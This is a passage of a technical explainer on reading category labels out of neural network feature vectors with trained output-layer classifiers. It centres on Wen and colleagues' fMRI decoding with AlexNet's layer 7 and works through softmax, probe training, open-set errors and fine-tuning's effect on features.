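# Turning a neural network's feature vectors into category labels with an output-layer classifier

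## Feature vectors, output layers and the claim of a general semantic space

An artificial neural network for recognising images is a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives and passes it on. The first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last produces a score for each possible category, such as "leopard" or "cherry". The list that a layer produces for an input is that layer's *feature vector* for the input. The layer's *feature space* is the space of all the vectors it could produce. It has one dimension for each number in the list, so each image corresponds to a point in the space.

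People can interpret a network's last layer because someone has named each of its scores. The values in the intermediate layers have no such names. A vector from one of these layers may contain enough information to tell a bird from a car, but people can't read the category from its few thousand numbers. The usual solution is to train a small classifier that assigns a category label to each vector, without changing the network itself.

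It is harder to say how much the success of this remedy shows about the network. A brain-imaging study by Wen, Shi and colleagues (2016), *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision*, is a good test case because the researchers drew a large conclusion as well as a modest one. They estimated feature vectors from the brain activity of people watching films and used a newly trained classifier to put words to those vectors. They also argued that the vectors belong to a general "semantic space", roughly a space of meanings, and that the classifier leaves this space unchanged. Their argument depends on the details of one particular network.

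### AlexNet, layer by layer

That network is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton introduced in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labeled by people. Their entry in that year's ImageNet competition averaged the predictions of several such networks. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

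AlexNet has eight layers. Its input is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers. Layers 1 to 5 are *convolutional*. Each slides a set of small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Layer 1 has 96 filters, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. Layers 6 to 8 are *fully connected*, so every unit in them takes every number from the layer before as input. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. In layers 1 to 7 it then replaces a negative result with zero, so feature vectors from these layers have no negative entries. The vectors shrink from several hundred thousand numbers after layer 1 to 43,264 after layer 5 and 4,096 after each of layers 6 and 7.

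Layer 7 is the *penultimate layer*, the last one before the *output layer*. Layer 8, the output layer, computes 1,000 weighted sums of layer 7's 4,096 outputs, one sum per category, using about 4.1 million weights. The *softmax* function turns these sums, called *logits*, into 1,000 probabilities that add up to one, and the category with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Labels enter this design only at the output layer. During training, Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the weights in every layer to raise the probability that the output layer gave to the correct label. Nobody specified what any of the 4,096 units in layer 7 should stand for. But layer 8 only takes weighted sums, so training pushed layer 7 towards vectors for which weighted sums are enough to tell the 1,000 categories apart. For this reason Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, thought it unsurprising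 that features close to the output should be linearly separable. Two categories are linearly separable when a flat boundary in the feature space can separate all the vectors of one from all the vectors of the other.

### The network's own labels and new ones

Any classifier that maps feature vectors to labels is a *readout*. The easiest readout to use for layer 7 is layer 8, which comes with the network and needs no further training. But layer 8 assigns only its 1,000 categories, which are kinds of things, so it is little help in determining whether a picture shows an indoor scene.

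The alternative is to discard layer 8 and train a replacement. One runs a set of labelled pictures through layers 1 to 7, records the vector each picture produces, and fits a new classifier to the pairs of vector and label. Layers 1 to 7 stay *frozen*, meaning that training changes only the new classifier's weights. *Fine-tuning*, by contrast, also continues training some or all of the lower layers, so the same picture produces a different vector afterwards.

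Freezing the network greatly reduces the amount of training data needed. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers, whereas a new output layer with 15 categories has 61,440 weights and 15 constants, about a thousandth as many. Donahue and colleagues trained their own copy of AlexNet's architecture on ImageNet, froze it and fitted simple classifiers to the outputs of its late layers. On Caltech-101, a standard collection of object pictures, training on 30 examples per category gave 86.9% accuracy with vectors from layer 6 and one or two percentage points less with vectors from layer 7. At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested how well a similar network would generalise to other picture collections by "just retraining the softmax classifier on top". The procedure was already familiar when Wen and colleagues adopted it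 from computer vision for their brain-imaging study.

### The argument of Wen and colleagues

Their experiment used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Three volunteers watched hours of short video clips in the scanner. From the recordings, Wen and colleagues built a *feature decoder*, a model that takes in brain activity and estimates the vector that AlexNet's layer 7 would produce for the frame on the screen. These vectors are hard to interpret directly, whether estimated or real, so the decoder needed a readout to turn its estimates into category labels. Wen and colleagues argue for using a readout, and for their conclusion about meaning, in five steps spread across the paper's methods and discussion.

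1. *Layer 7 supports both fine and coarse categories.* AlexNet's own output layer sorts pictures into 1,000 fine-grained categories on the strength of layer 7's numbers alone. Wen and colleagues infer that the same numbers are "generalizable and inclusive enough" to represent the content of their films and to support a coarser division. Many of the original categories did not suit the films, so they chose 15 broad ones, among them bird, car, ship, face, indoor and exercise. With "bird" the inference is easy to follow, since a vector that separates one kind of bird from another should also separate birds from ships. "Indoor" and "exercise" name a setting and an activity, and one cannot get them simply by merging kinds of object.

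2. *The features transfer to other tasks.* Here they cite Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, who took a frozen ImageNet network and fitted linear classifiers to its vectors for a series of tasks, each further than the last from what the network had learned to do. The series ran from naming objects in everyday photographs, through indoor scenes, bird species and flowers, to attributes of people and objects. On 67 kinds of indoor scene the plain version reached 58.4% accuracy. A version with extra cropped and rotated training pictures and a rescaling of the vectors reached 69.0%, and the best method without a neural network stood at 64.0%. The network was OverFeat, a close relative of AlexNet, and the vectors came from its first fully connected layer, whose counterpart in AlexNet is layer 6.

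3. *Layer 7 is therefore a "generalizable semantic space".* This is the conclusion about meaning. Wen and colleagues describe the space as one that emerges step by step from the visual features of the lower layers, and they treat the 4,096 numbers as the semantic information about a picture. Their usage wavers a little. The diagram that introduces the study places the semantic space in layer 8, with its named categories, while the methods and the discussion place it in layer 7.

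4. *A new output layer can be trained without changing the layers below.* They did this for their 15 categories, with labelled ImageNet pictures and frozen lower layers. No brain data went into the training of this classifier.

5. *Labels can therefore be replaced "without redefining the semantic space".* Since the feature decoder aims at layer 7 and the classifier starts from layer 7, the two are separate parts. In the words of the paper, the classifier "effectively translates a vector representation to a word", and the decoded vector itself is "independent of the definition of categories".

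The fifth step makes it easier to add categories later. If a laboratory builds a decoder that maps brain activity directly to a fixed list of categories and then wants a sixteenth, it has to fit the decoder to the brain recordings again, and the recordings may contain too few examples of the new category to learn from. Wen and colleagues contrast their approach with a categorical method that Huth and colleagues had recently published. In the design used by Wen and colleagues, a new list of words requires new labelled photographs, which are plentiful, while the mapping from brain activity to vectors, which is harder to build, stays the same. They expect users to draw on ever larger collections of labelled pictures to set up "various interpretations" of the same decoded vectors.

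The word "independent" could mean only that the 15 categories are not used to estimate the vector, so replacing them with 20 others would not change the estimate. It could also mean that the vector does not depend on any set of categories. This broader claim is harder to defend because layers 1 to 7 were trained using 1,000 ImageNet categories. The paper does not specify which meaning is intended.

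### Three senses of "semantic space"

The argument's central phrase, "semantic space", is similarly loose. It can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

In the *readout sense*, a feature space is semantic for a given set of meaningful labels and a given type of classifier if some setting of the classifier's weights yields the right label for most new inputs. The same space may therefore be semantic for "bird" and "car" but not for "expensive" and "cheap", or fail with a linear classifier but succeed with a more flexible one.

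The *distance sense* is a stronger claim about the geometry, namely that vectors lie close together when their inputs are alike in meaning and far apart when they are not. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in the journal reprint of the AlexNet paper, gave an early illustration. For each of five test pictures, they found the six training pictures whose vectors in the last hidden layer (layer 7) were closest in straight-line distance. The retrieved dogs and elephants appeared in a variety of poses, and their pixels generally did not resemble those of the test picture. If two vectors lie close together, they wrote, one can say that the network's higher levels "consider them to be similar". When Donahue and colleagues reduced vectors from layer 6 to two dimensions for plotting, indoor and outdoor scenes formed separate clusters, although the training labels had never included that distinction.

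A space can be semantic in the readout sense without being semantic in the distance sense. Suppose each picture is represented by two numbers. The first is 1 for birds and −1 for cars, and the second is the brightness of the background on a scale from 0 to 100. A classifier that uses only the first number labels every picture correctly. But a bird against a dark sky, at (1, 0), is 2 units from a car at night, at (−1, 0), and 100 units from a bird in full sun, at (1, 100). A picture's nearest neighbours are therefore pictures with similar backgrounds, not necessarily pictures from the same category.

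In the *use sense*, a space is semantic if the network's later layers rely on its meaningful structure to compute their answer. In AlexNet only layer 8 comes after layer 7, so this depends on how layer 8 computes the 1,000 original scores from the layer 7 vector. One can test this by shifting the vector along the direction that a classifier associates with "indoor", for example, and checking whether the scores change in a way that fits that label. The accuracy of a newly trained readout cannot settle the question, because the readout may rely on a pattern in the vectors that layer 8 does not use.

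The 1,000 fine categories in step 1 come from AlexNet's own output layer, whose only input is layer 7, so they bear on use as well as readout. The 15 coarse categories in the same step come from a classifier that Wen and colleagues added, so they bear only on readout. Transfer, in step 2, also belongs to the readout sense and adds to the labels that can be read out. According to steps 4 and 5, the vectors stay fixed while the words change. That would be true of any frozen layer, including layer 1 with its edges and colours, so it doesn't support any of the three senses by itself.

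Only step 3 means something different in each sense. As a summary of steps 1 and 2, it is a readout claim covering a very wide range of labels. The word "space" also suggests that neighbouring points have related meanings. This is a distance claim, and the relevant evidence is the kind that Krizhevsky and Donahue looked for in neighbours and clusters. The difference matters particularly for brain decoding, because a feature decoder's prediction is near the true vector but never exactly equal to it. If distances follow meaning, a small error should still produce a related word, but otherwise an error of the same size could change the output from "bird" to "car".

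## How a classifier turns a feature vector into a word

The classifier affects how far an estimated feature vector can be from the true one before the label changes from "bird" to "car". Wen and colleagues trained a classifier with the same form as AlexNet's layer 8, which computes a set of weighted sums and then applies a softmax. A reader can work through the calculation by hand if the vector is short enough.

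### From the vector to a probability for each word

Let f be the feature vector. For every word on its list, the readout has a row of weights, one weight for each number in f, and one added constant, the *bias*. If W stands for all the rows together and b for the biases, the logits are

z = Wf + b

Each row gives the weighted sum for one word. A positive weight makes a number count in favour of the word, and a negative weight makes it count against.

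Softmax then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

q(word) = exp(z of that word) / sum of exp(z) over all words

The word with the highest logit has the highest probability. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A word whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.718 times as probable.

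Take a vector of three numbers, f = (2, 1, 3), a list of three words, and biases of zero.

| Word | Weights | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 7.389 | 0.705 |
| car | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2.718 | 0.259 |
| flower | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.368 | 0.035 |

The flower logit, for instance, is −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = −1. The output is "bird". Every word gives the third number a weight of 0, so only the first two affect the result. "Bird" has a higher logit than "car" whenever the first number is larger than the second, and the boundary between the two words is the plane where those numbers are equal. The vector (2, 1, 3) lies about 0.71 from that plane. If a feature decoder estimated it as (1.4, 1.6, 3), an error of only 0.85, the readout would return "car".

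### How training sets the weights

Training uses labelled pictures. Each label becomes a target p, a list with a 1 for the correct word and a 0 for every other word. The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the probabilities q fit the target. Because the target has a single 1, the loss is −log q(correct word), using the natural logarithm. If the picture in the example shows a bird, the loss is 0.349. If it shows a flower, the loss is 3.349. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct word approaches zero. Wen and colleagues write their objective as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the target. A target with a single 1 has zero entropy, so here the two are equal.

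To reduce the loss, one needs its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The loss equals the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the logit of the correct word. Its rate of change with respect to any word's logit is therefore q − p for that word. Each weight affects the logit in proportion to the number in f that it multiplies, so the gradient for a word's row of weights is

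(q − p) × f

*Gradient descent* subtracts a small multiple of this from the weights. The multiple is the learning rate. With "bird" as the true label, a learning rate of 0.1 and the biases held at zero, one update gives:

| Word | q − p | Gradient | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | −0.295 | (−0.589, −0.295, −0.884) | (1.059, 0.029, 0.088) |
| car | 0.259 | (0.519, 0.259, 0.778) | (−0.052, 0.974, −0.078) |
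| flower | 0.035 | (0.070, 0.035, 0.105) | (−1.007, 0.996, −0.011) |

The update adds a small multiple of f to the bird row and subtracts small multiples of f from the other two rows, subtracting more from the row with the larger error. The vector f is still (2, 1, 3), but the logits for the same picture become 2.41, 0.64 and −1.05. The probability of "bird" rises from 0.705 to 0.833, and the loss falls to 0.183.

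Training repeats this step over all the pictures, usually averaging the gradient over a batch. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted readouts of this form to many layers of several networks. They point out that the problem is *convex*, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum where the loss is above its best value. This makes a readout much more predictable than a whole network, where different random starting weights can lead to different solutions. The fitted readout depends almost entirely on the vectors, the labels and the penalty on large weights.

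That penalty is the *regularisation*. Without it, once every training picture has the right label, training can keep lowering the loss by making all the weights larger. Doubling every weight in the first table raises the probability of "bird" from 0.705 to 0.879 without changing the order of the words. Wen and colleagues used L2 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. A weight then stays large only if it reduces the error enough to offset its penalty.

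The penalty also limits *overfitting*. With 4,096 numbers per picture, some will match the training labels by chance, and a readout that relies on them will fail on new pictures. Alain and Bengio warn that a readout with too many features can overfit in this way, so they consider the loss on pictures held out of training more meaningful than the loss on the training pictures.

### The fifteen words

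The readout that Wen and colleagues trained on the frozen layer 7 has 15 words. Four name animals (bird, insect, land animal and water animal), two name parts of plants (flower and fruit) and three name vehicles (car, ship and airplane). Another three concern humans (people, face and exercise), and the last three describe settings (indoor, outdoor and natural scene).

Wen and colleagues drew about 20,500 training pictures from ImageNet, nearly 1,400 for each of the 15 categories. They used 3,075 pictures, equal to 15% of the training set, for validation, and set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. Training made 100 passes through the pictures in batches of 128. On a separate test set of about 3,500 pictures, the word the classifier rated most probable was wrong 13.16% of the time. Random guessing among 15 equally common words would be wrong about 93% of the time.

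This is good evidence that layer 7 is semantic in the readout sense for these 15 words, at least for photographs of this kind. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and Wen and colleagues had checked both sets and replaced mislabelled pictures. Film frames are not selected in this way. The 13.16% is also an average over very different kinds of words, so results could be near-perfect for "flower" and poor for "outdoor".

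The words on the list overlap, since a face belongs to a person, and people exercise either indoors or outdoors. But each target contains a single 1, so a portrait labeled "face" trains the readout to give "people" a probability of zero, while a similar portrait labeled "people" trains it to give "face" zero. Some of the errors counted in the score may therefore be cases where both the predicted word and the label fit the picture.

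### A forced choice from a fixed list

The readout returns a row number, and a person has assigned the word "bird" to that row. Replacing "bird" with "Vogel" would leave every probability the same because the calculation doesn't use the word. In practice, the output "bird" means that the vector fits the pictures labeled "bird" better than it fits those with any other label on the list.

The list of possible categories is given in advance. Stanford CS231n's lecture slides *Image Classification* (2025) introduce the task with the words "assume given a set of possible labels". *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018) treats the softmax formula as a conditional probability, the probability of a category given that the input belongs to one of the listed categories. The 0.705 in the example means that if the picture shows a bird, a car or a flower, the probability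 of a bird is 0.705. Softmax does not give the probability that the picture shows one of those three things.

Without the bird row, the logits for (2, 1, 3) are 1 for "car" and −1 for "flower", which give probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. The probability of "car" has risen from 0.26 to 0.88, although neither the vector nor the car weights have changed.

A photograph of a penguin has no exact match among the 15 words, but "bird", "water animal", "land animal", "outdoor" and "natural scene" could all apply. "Bird" seems the most likely result, but that depends on which animals were in the training pictures for each word. A penguin should fit "bird" better if the water animals were all fish and whales, but the result is less clear if they included seabirds. AlexNet's original list includes the king penguin, so layer 8 can give the same vector a more specific name. A readout trained on "car",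 "ship" and "fruit" would still return one of those words, which would be wrong. Each new list of this kind needs a newly trained readout, though some later readouts accept new words without retraining.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, report that only a small fraction of inputs from outside the listed categories get a low probability for every category. In their examples from an ImageNet network, a picture of rocks was labeled "baseball", and a fish from outside the list was labeled "hammerhead shark". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain that confidence can be misplaced because training teaches a classifier only what separates the listed categories from one another. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that has some feature that happens to separate cats from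 dogs.

The three-word example can reproduce the effect. Suppose the first number in f measures how much of the picture consists of outstretched wings against the sky. A picture of an airplane might then give f = (5, 0, 1), with logits of 5, 0 and −5. The probability of "bird" would be 0.993, higher than the 0.705 for the actual bird.

A common remedy, which *DCAC* (2026) also builds on, is to compute a score from the logits and reject any input whose score falls below a threshold. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), unlisted inputs typically have higher logits than listed ones for the words the classifier doesn't choose. But this is only a tendency, and the airplane at (5, 0, 1) would easily pass such a test. Bendale and Boult found that a threshold on the softmax probability helps somewhat but is still weak. They also note that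 nobody can collect examples of everything that is not on the list, so adding a sixteenth category called "other" doesn't solve the problem either.

A scene with two objects causes a different difficulty. Suppose a bird is sitting on a car and the vector is (2, 2, 3). The logits are 2, 2 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.468 for "bird", 0.468 for "car" and 0.063 for "flower". A blurred picture of a single object that might be a bird or a car could give the same result. Because the probabilities must add up to one, they do not show whether the picture contains both objects or only one of them. Listing the top few words, as Wen and colleagues did for their film frames, can include both objects but does not resolve the ambiguity.

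One could instead train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each word. Several words, or none, could then have a high probability for the same picture. But this requires pictures labelled for the presence or absence of every word, and ImageNet's standard labels name only one category per picture.

### Choosing the nearest average instead

A simpler readout needs no gradient descent. It averages the feature vectors of the training pictures in each category, then labels a new vector with the word for the category whose average is closest. Suppose the averages are (3, 1, 2) for birds, (1, 3, 2) for cars and (0, 2, 1) for flowers. The squared distances from (2, 1, 3) to these averages are 2, 6 and 9, so the word is again "bird".

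This looks like a different kind of procedure, but with ordinary straight-line distance it is a special case of the same linear readout. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the short derivation. For a category average c, the squared distance expands to

f·f − 2c·f + c·c

where the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. The first term is the same for every category, so it cannot affect the choice. Picking the smallest distance therefore means picking the largest value of 2c·f − c·c. That is a logit with weights 2c and bias −c·c. For the bird average, the weights are (6, 2, 4), the bias is −14 and the logit is 12. Cars get 8 and flowers get 5.

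The nearest-average rule gets its weights from the average feature vector for each word, so adding a new word leaves the existing averages unchanged, whereas a softmax readout normally needs retraining on the whole list. However, the nearest-average rule treats all directions in the feature space as equally important. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) states that for this rule to be the best possible, each category's vectors must form a round Gaussian cloud, all the clouds must have the same spread, and the categories must be equally common.

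The earlier example of birds and cars against backgrounds of varying brightness violates the first condition badly. The first number was 1 for birds and −1 for cars, and the second was the brightness, from 0 to 100. If the bird pictures are somewhat brighter, the averages might be (1, 60) for birds and (−1, 40) for cars. A bird photographed at dusk, with the vector (1, 10), is then 50 units from the bird average and about 30 from the car average, so the rule returns "car". Softmax training can produce a classifier that ignores the brightness and uses only the first number.

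For a network's own categories, the output layer and the nearest-average rule can end up agreeing. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training three types of network after they stopped making errors on the training pictures. Each category's last-layer vectors drew closer to their average, and the output layer came to choose the category with the nearest average. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on this link to use the output layer's weights as a practical stand-in for the averages.

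But this result concerns the categories that the whole network was trained on, and it doesn't necessarily hold for a new word such as "bird". If the vectors for each ImageNet bird species gather around a separate point, the average of all the bird vectors may lie between those points, in a region with few bird vectors.

Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features*, used a version of the rule to assign words to vectors estimated from brain activity. They computed average vectors for 15,372 ImageNet categories and chose the category whose average had the highest correlation with the estimated vector, instead of the smallest distance from it. When there are many candidate categories, even a wrong word can be informative. In one of their examples, with 1,000 candidates, a duck was labeled a "solitaire", which is another kind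 of bird.

The nearest-average rule still forces a choice, because some average is always the nearest. But it can be adapted to reject any vector that is too far from all the averages. Bendale and Boult's OpenMax method does this, measuring distance in the space of the 1,000 category scores rather than in layer 7. OpenMax rejected unlisted pictures more reliably than a threshold on the softmax probability. They still had to keep such a threshold, because a picture of an unlisted shark species may lie close to the average for a listed one.

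Li and colleagues consider distance unreliable as well. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors largely overlapped with the cats', since the network had never needed to tell the two apart. A standard distance measure scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from the listed categories, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In networks trained on ImageNet, measuring distance only along the most useful directions improved detection of unlisted pictures by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the useful directions varied with the kind of unlisted picture, so one cannot choose them without knowing in advance which kind will appear.

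### Where human judgement enters

People choose the words on the list and the pictures used as examples of each word. Wen and colleagues chose words to suit their films and used the same number of pictures for each. If they had used ten times as many pictures of birds as of ships, training would have made the classifier more likely to choose "bird" in doubtful cases.

The labels come from earlier human decisions. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes how the makers of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of a given category, then asked people whether that category was present in each picture, which is different from asking what the picture mainly shows. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that more than a fifth of the pictures studied contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories. For 650 of 2,156 such pictures, most annotators chose a main object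 other than the one on the label.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be incorrect. For example, one picture labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another 3.8% of the pictures showed nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and 33.3% deserved more than one label. Earlier relabelling projects had found that between 11.0% and 21.6% deserved more than one. This share depends partly on the annotators' instructions. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original aim of labelling every visible object, which they later gave up because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked.

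These figures don't translate directly into an error rate for the 15-word readout. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training pictures, and Wen and colleagues checked their own selection by eye. Coarse words also hide many fine-grained mistakes. One of the corrected labels had called a sidewinder a Saharan horned viper, but both snakes would count as a "land animal". Checking for wrong labels helps much less with pictures that have several right ones. A photograph of a bird in a meadow is a correct example of "bird", "outdoor" and "natural scene", and the readout learns whichever of these words someone chose as its label.

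## Whether the readout leaves the feature space unchanged

Wen and colleagues kept every layer below their new classifier fixed and concluded that new labels do not redefine the feature space. This is right in the sense that each picture still produces the same vector after a new readout is trained, but it would be wrong to infer that everything in the vector affects the label. Almost all the directions in layer 7's feature space have no effect on a readout with 15 words, so a vector can change a great deal along them without changing the word.

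### Why freezing preserves the vectors

In the running example, where a picture of a bird has the vector f = (2, 1, 3), one can calculate how fast the loss changes with each number in f, as well as with each weight. Each word's error, q − p, is multiplied by the weight that links the word to that number, and the products are added up:

gradient with respect to f = Wᵀ(q − p) ≈ (−0.330, 0.295, 0)

For instance, the first entry is 1 × (−0.295) + (−1) × 0.035. The loss would fall if the picture's first number rose and its second number fell.

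When a whole network is trained, backpropagation carries this gradient down through the layers and adjusts their weights. When the lower layers are frozen, the calculation stops at the readout and no weight below it changes, so the bird picture gives (2, 1, 3) both before and after the readout is trained. The vector therefore can't depend on the 15 words that Wen and colleagues chose, although it still depends on the 1,000 categories used to train AlexNet.

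If the network is still training, its feature vectors keep changing even when the readout's gradient is blocked. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) describes two ways to fit linear probes during training. One is to attach the probes as extra layers and stop their gradients from entering the network, which fits them to vectors that are still shifting. The other is to collect vectors at a particular stage and fit a probe to those, which gives a readout suited to the network at that stage.

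### How the vectors can change anyway

A network with frozen weights can still produce different vectors for the same picture, usually because of *batch normalisation*, a type of layer in most modern image networks. This layer subtracts a mean from each number and divides the result by a standard deviation. *Partial transfusion* (2021) explains that the layer has two modes. In training mode, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of pictures and updates a stored running average of each. In inference mode, it uses the stored averages.

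For example, a value of 5 becomes 1 in a batch with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, but 0 in a batch with a mean of 5. A picture's vector therefore depends on which other pictures are in the batch. The stored averages also change, so the vectors may be different even after the network returns to inference mode.

Freezing a layer's weights and choosing whether it runs in training or inference mode are separate settings. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning*, a guide to the Keras software library, warns readers not to confuse them, and its example code explicitly puts the frozen network into inference mode.

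*K for the Price of 1* (2018) reports experiments that trained only the last layer of the MobileNetV2 network, with the normalisation statistics either frozen or readjusted to the new pictures. Readjusting them changes the feature vectors, and the effect on accuracy varied between datasets. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.3% on types of aircraft and from 51.4% to 43.6% on models of car. It stayed almost the same on flowers, and rose from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories.

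AlexNet uses *dropout* but not batch normalisation. During training, dropout sets a random half of the outputs of layers 6 and 7 to zero. Anyone recording AlexNet's vectors has to switch dropout off, or the same picture will give a different vector each time.

People also alter vectors on purpose before classifying them. For example, they may reduce the number of dimensions, often with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. These may not be the directions that matter for the labels. In the earlier example of birds and cars against backgrounds of varying brightness, reducing the two numbers to one with PCA would keep little besides brightness.

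Rescaling is another common step. *AgriPath* (2026), a study of crop diseases, divided each frozen vector by its length before classifying it. This turns both (2, 1, 3) and (4, 2, 6) into about (0.53, 0.27, 0.80), so the classifier cannot tell them apart. With the weights from the running example, the classifier still outputs "bird", but the probability of "bird" falls from 0.705 to 0.452.

Neither step changes the network. But the labels now belong to the processed vectors, so the output of a feature decoder needs the same processing before it goes to the classifier. (An invertible linear remapping is less of a problem for the labels, since new weights can undo it, though it does change the distances between vectors.)

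### What fine-tuning does to the vectors

Fine-tuning passes the gradient back to the lower layers. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) works out the consequences for a network simple enough to analyse exactly.

Suppose the network computes a single feature from two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂, and the readout multiplies it by a weight v. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the training examples. Training a linear probe leaves the feature unchanged and gives v = 2, which is correct for every input.

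Fine-tuning adjusts v and the feature at the same time. If v starts at zero and the steps are very small, training ends with v ≈ 1.25 and f ≈ 1.60x₁ + x₂. This fits the training examples exactly, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but an input of (0, 1) gives 1.25 instead of 2. The coefficient of x₂ never changed because no training example involved x₂, while v adapted to the new coefficient of x₁. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

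They then compared fine-tuning with linear probing on image networks, using ten test sets that differed from the training pictures. One experiment trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, and another trained on satellite pictures of North America and tested on Africa and Europe. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures (85.1% against 82.9% for a linear probe) but less accurate on the ten test sets that differed (59.3% against 66.2%).

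Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the vectors moved. On pictures of 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar kinds of picture by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the gap is small. Training the readout first and then fine-tuning the whole network reduced the movements to 0.0011 and 0.0009. It also gave the best average accuracy on shifted pictures, 68.9%.

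When the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures, or when the original features were poorer, fine-tuning did better than freezing on the shifted pictures too.

Researchers have since found much larger changes in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP's image vectors before and after fine-tuning. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of pictures in two feature spaces. A CKA of 1 means the two patterns are the same, apart from rotation and uniform scaling. After ordinary fine-tuning, the CKA was 0.40.

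They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the original vectors. This model describes each vector as a combination of a few components from a large dictionary. Only 19% of the components it found remained after fine-tuning. A penalty on moving the vectors kept CKA at 1.00 to two decimal places, but only 67% of the components remained. The overall geometry of a space can therefore appear unchanged while its components change.

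Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of CLIP's original ability survives. Before any fine-tuning, CLIP could name 61.33% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures correctly without having trained on those categories. Xia adapted it to a different task, classifying land use in satellite pictures, and then repeated the CIFAR-100 test. The results show a clear trade-off:

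| Method | Accuracy on satellite pictures | Share of CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, network frozen | 85.1% | all |
| LoRA (small corrections added to some weights) | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 97.2% | 41.2% |

Full fine-tuning on traffic signs kept only 7.0%. Part of the loss is reversible. When Xia averaged the weights of the network fully fine-tuned on satellite pictures with the original weights, the share kept rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, and accuracy on the satellite pictures was still 94.5%.

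Fine-tuning harms some networks more than others. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares fine-tuning with a frozen probe on models of electrical brain recordings, and fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, while CBraMod gained accuracy in 19 of 25. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, which is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because they didn't include any of the remedies for distortion.

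A change in the vectors can also be worthwhile. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that partly fine-tuned vision models generalised better than frozen ones in all but one case, even though their vectors had become worse for classifying ImageNet pictures. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that a simple network can learn a missing feature while its existing features stay in place, in the limiting case where the readout learns far faster than the layer below it. In the same setting, training the readout first and the whole network afterwards does not fully succeed, because the readout first uses the existing features to compensate for the missing one.

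Even a useful change to the feature space would have required Wen and colleagues to fit their feature decoder to the brain recordings again.

### What the labels leave out

The readout can leave a vector unchanged while much of the vector's content has no effect on the label. In the running example, every word gives the third number a weight of 0, so if the vector changes from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 1, 300), the logits are still 2, 1 and −1.

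The general rule follows from the formula for the logits. Adding some vector v to f gives

W(f + v) + b = (Wf + b) + Wv

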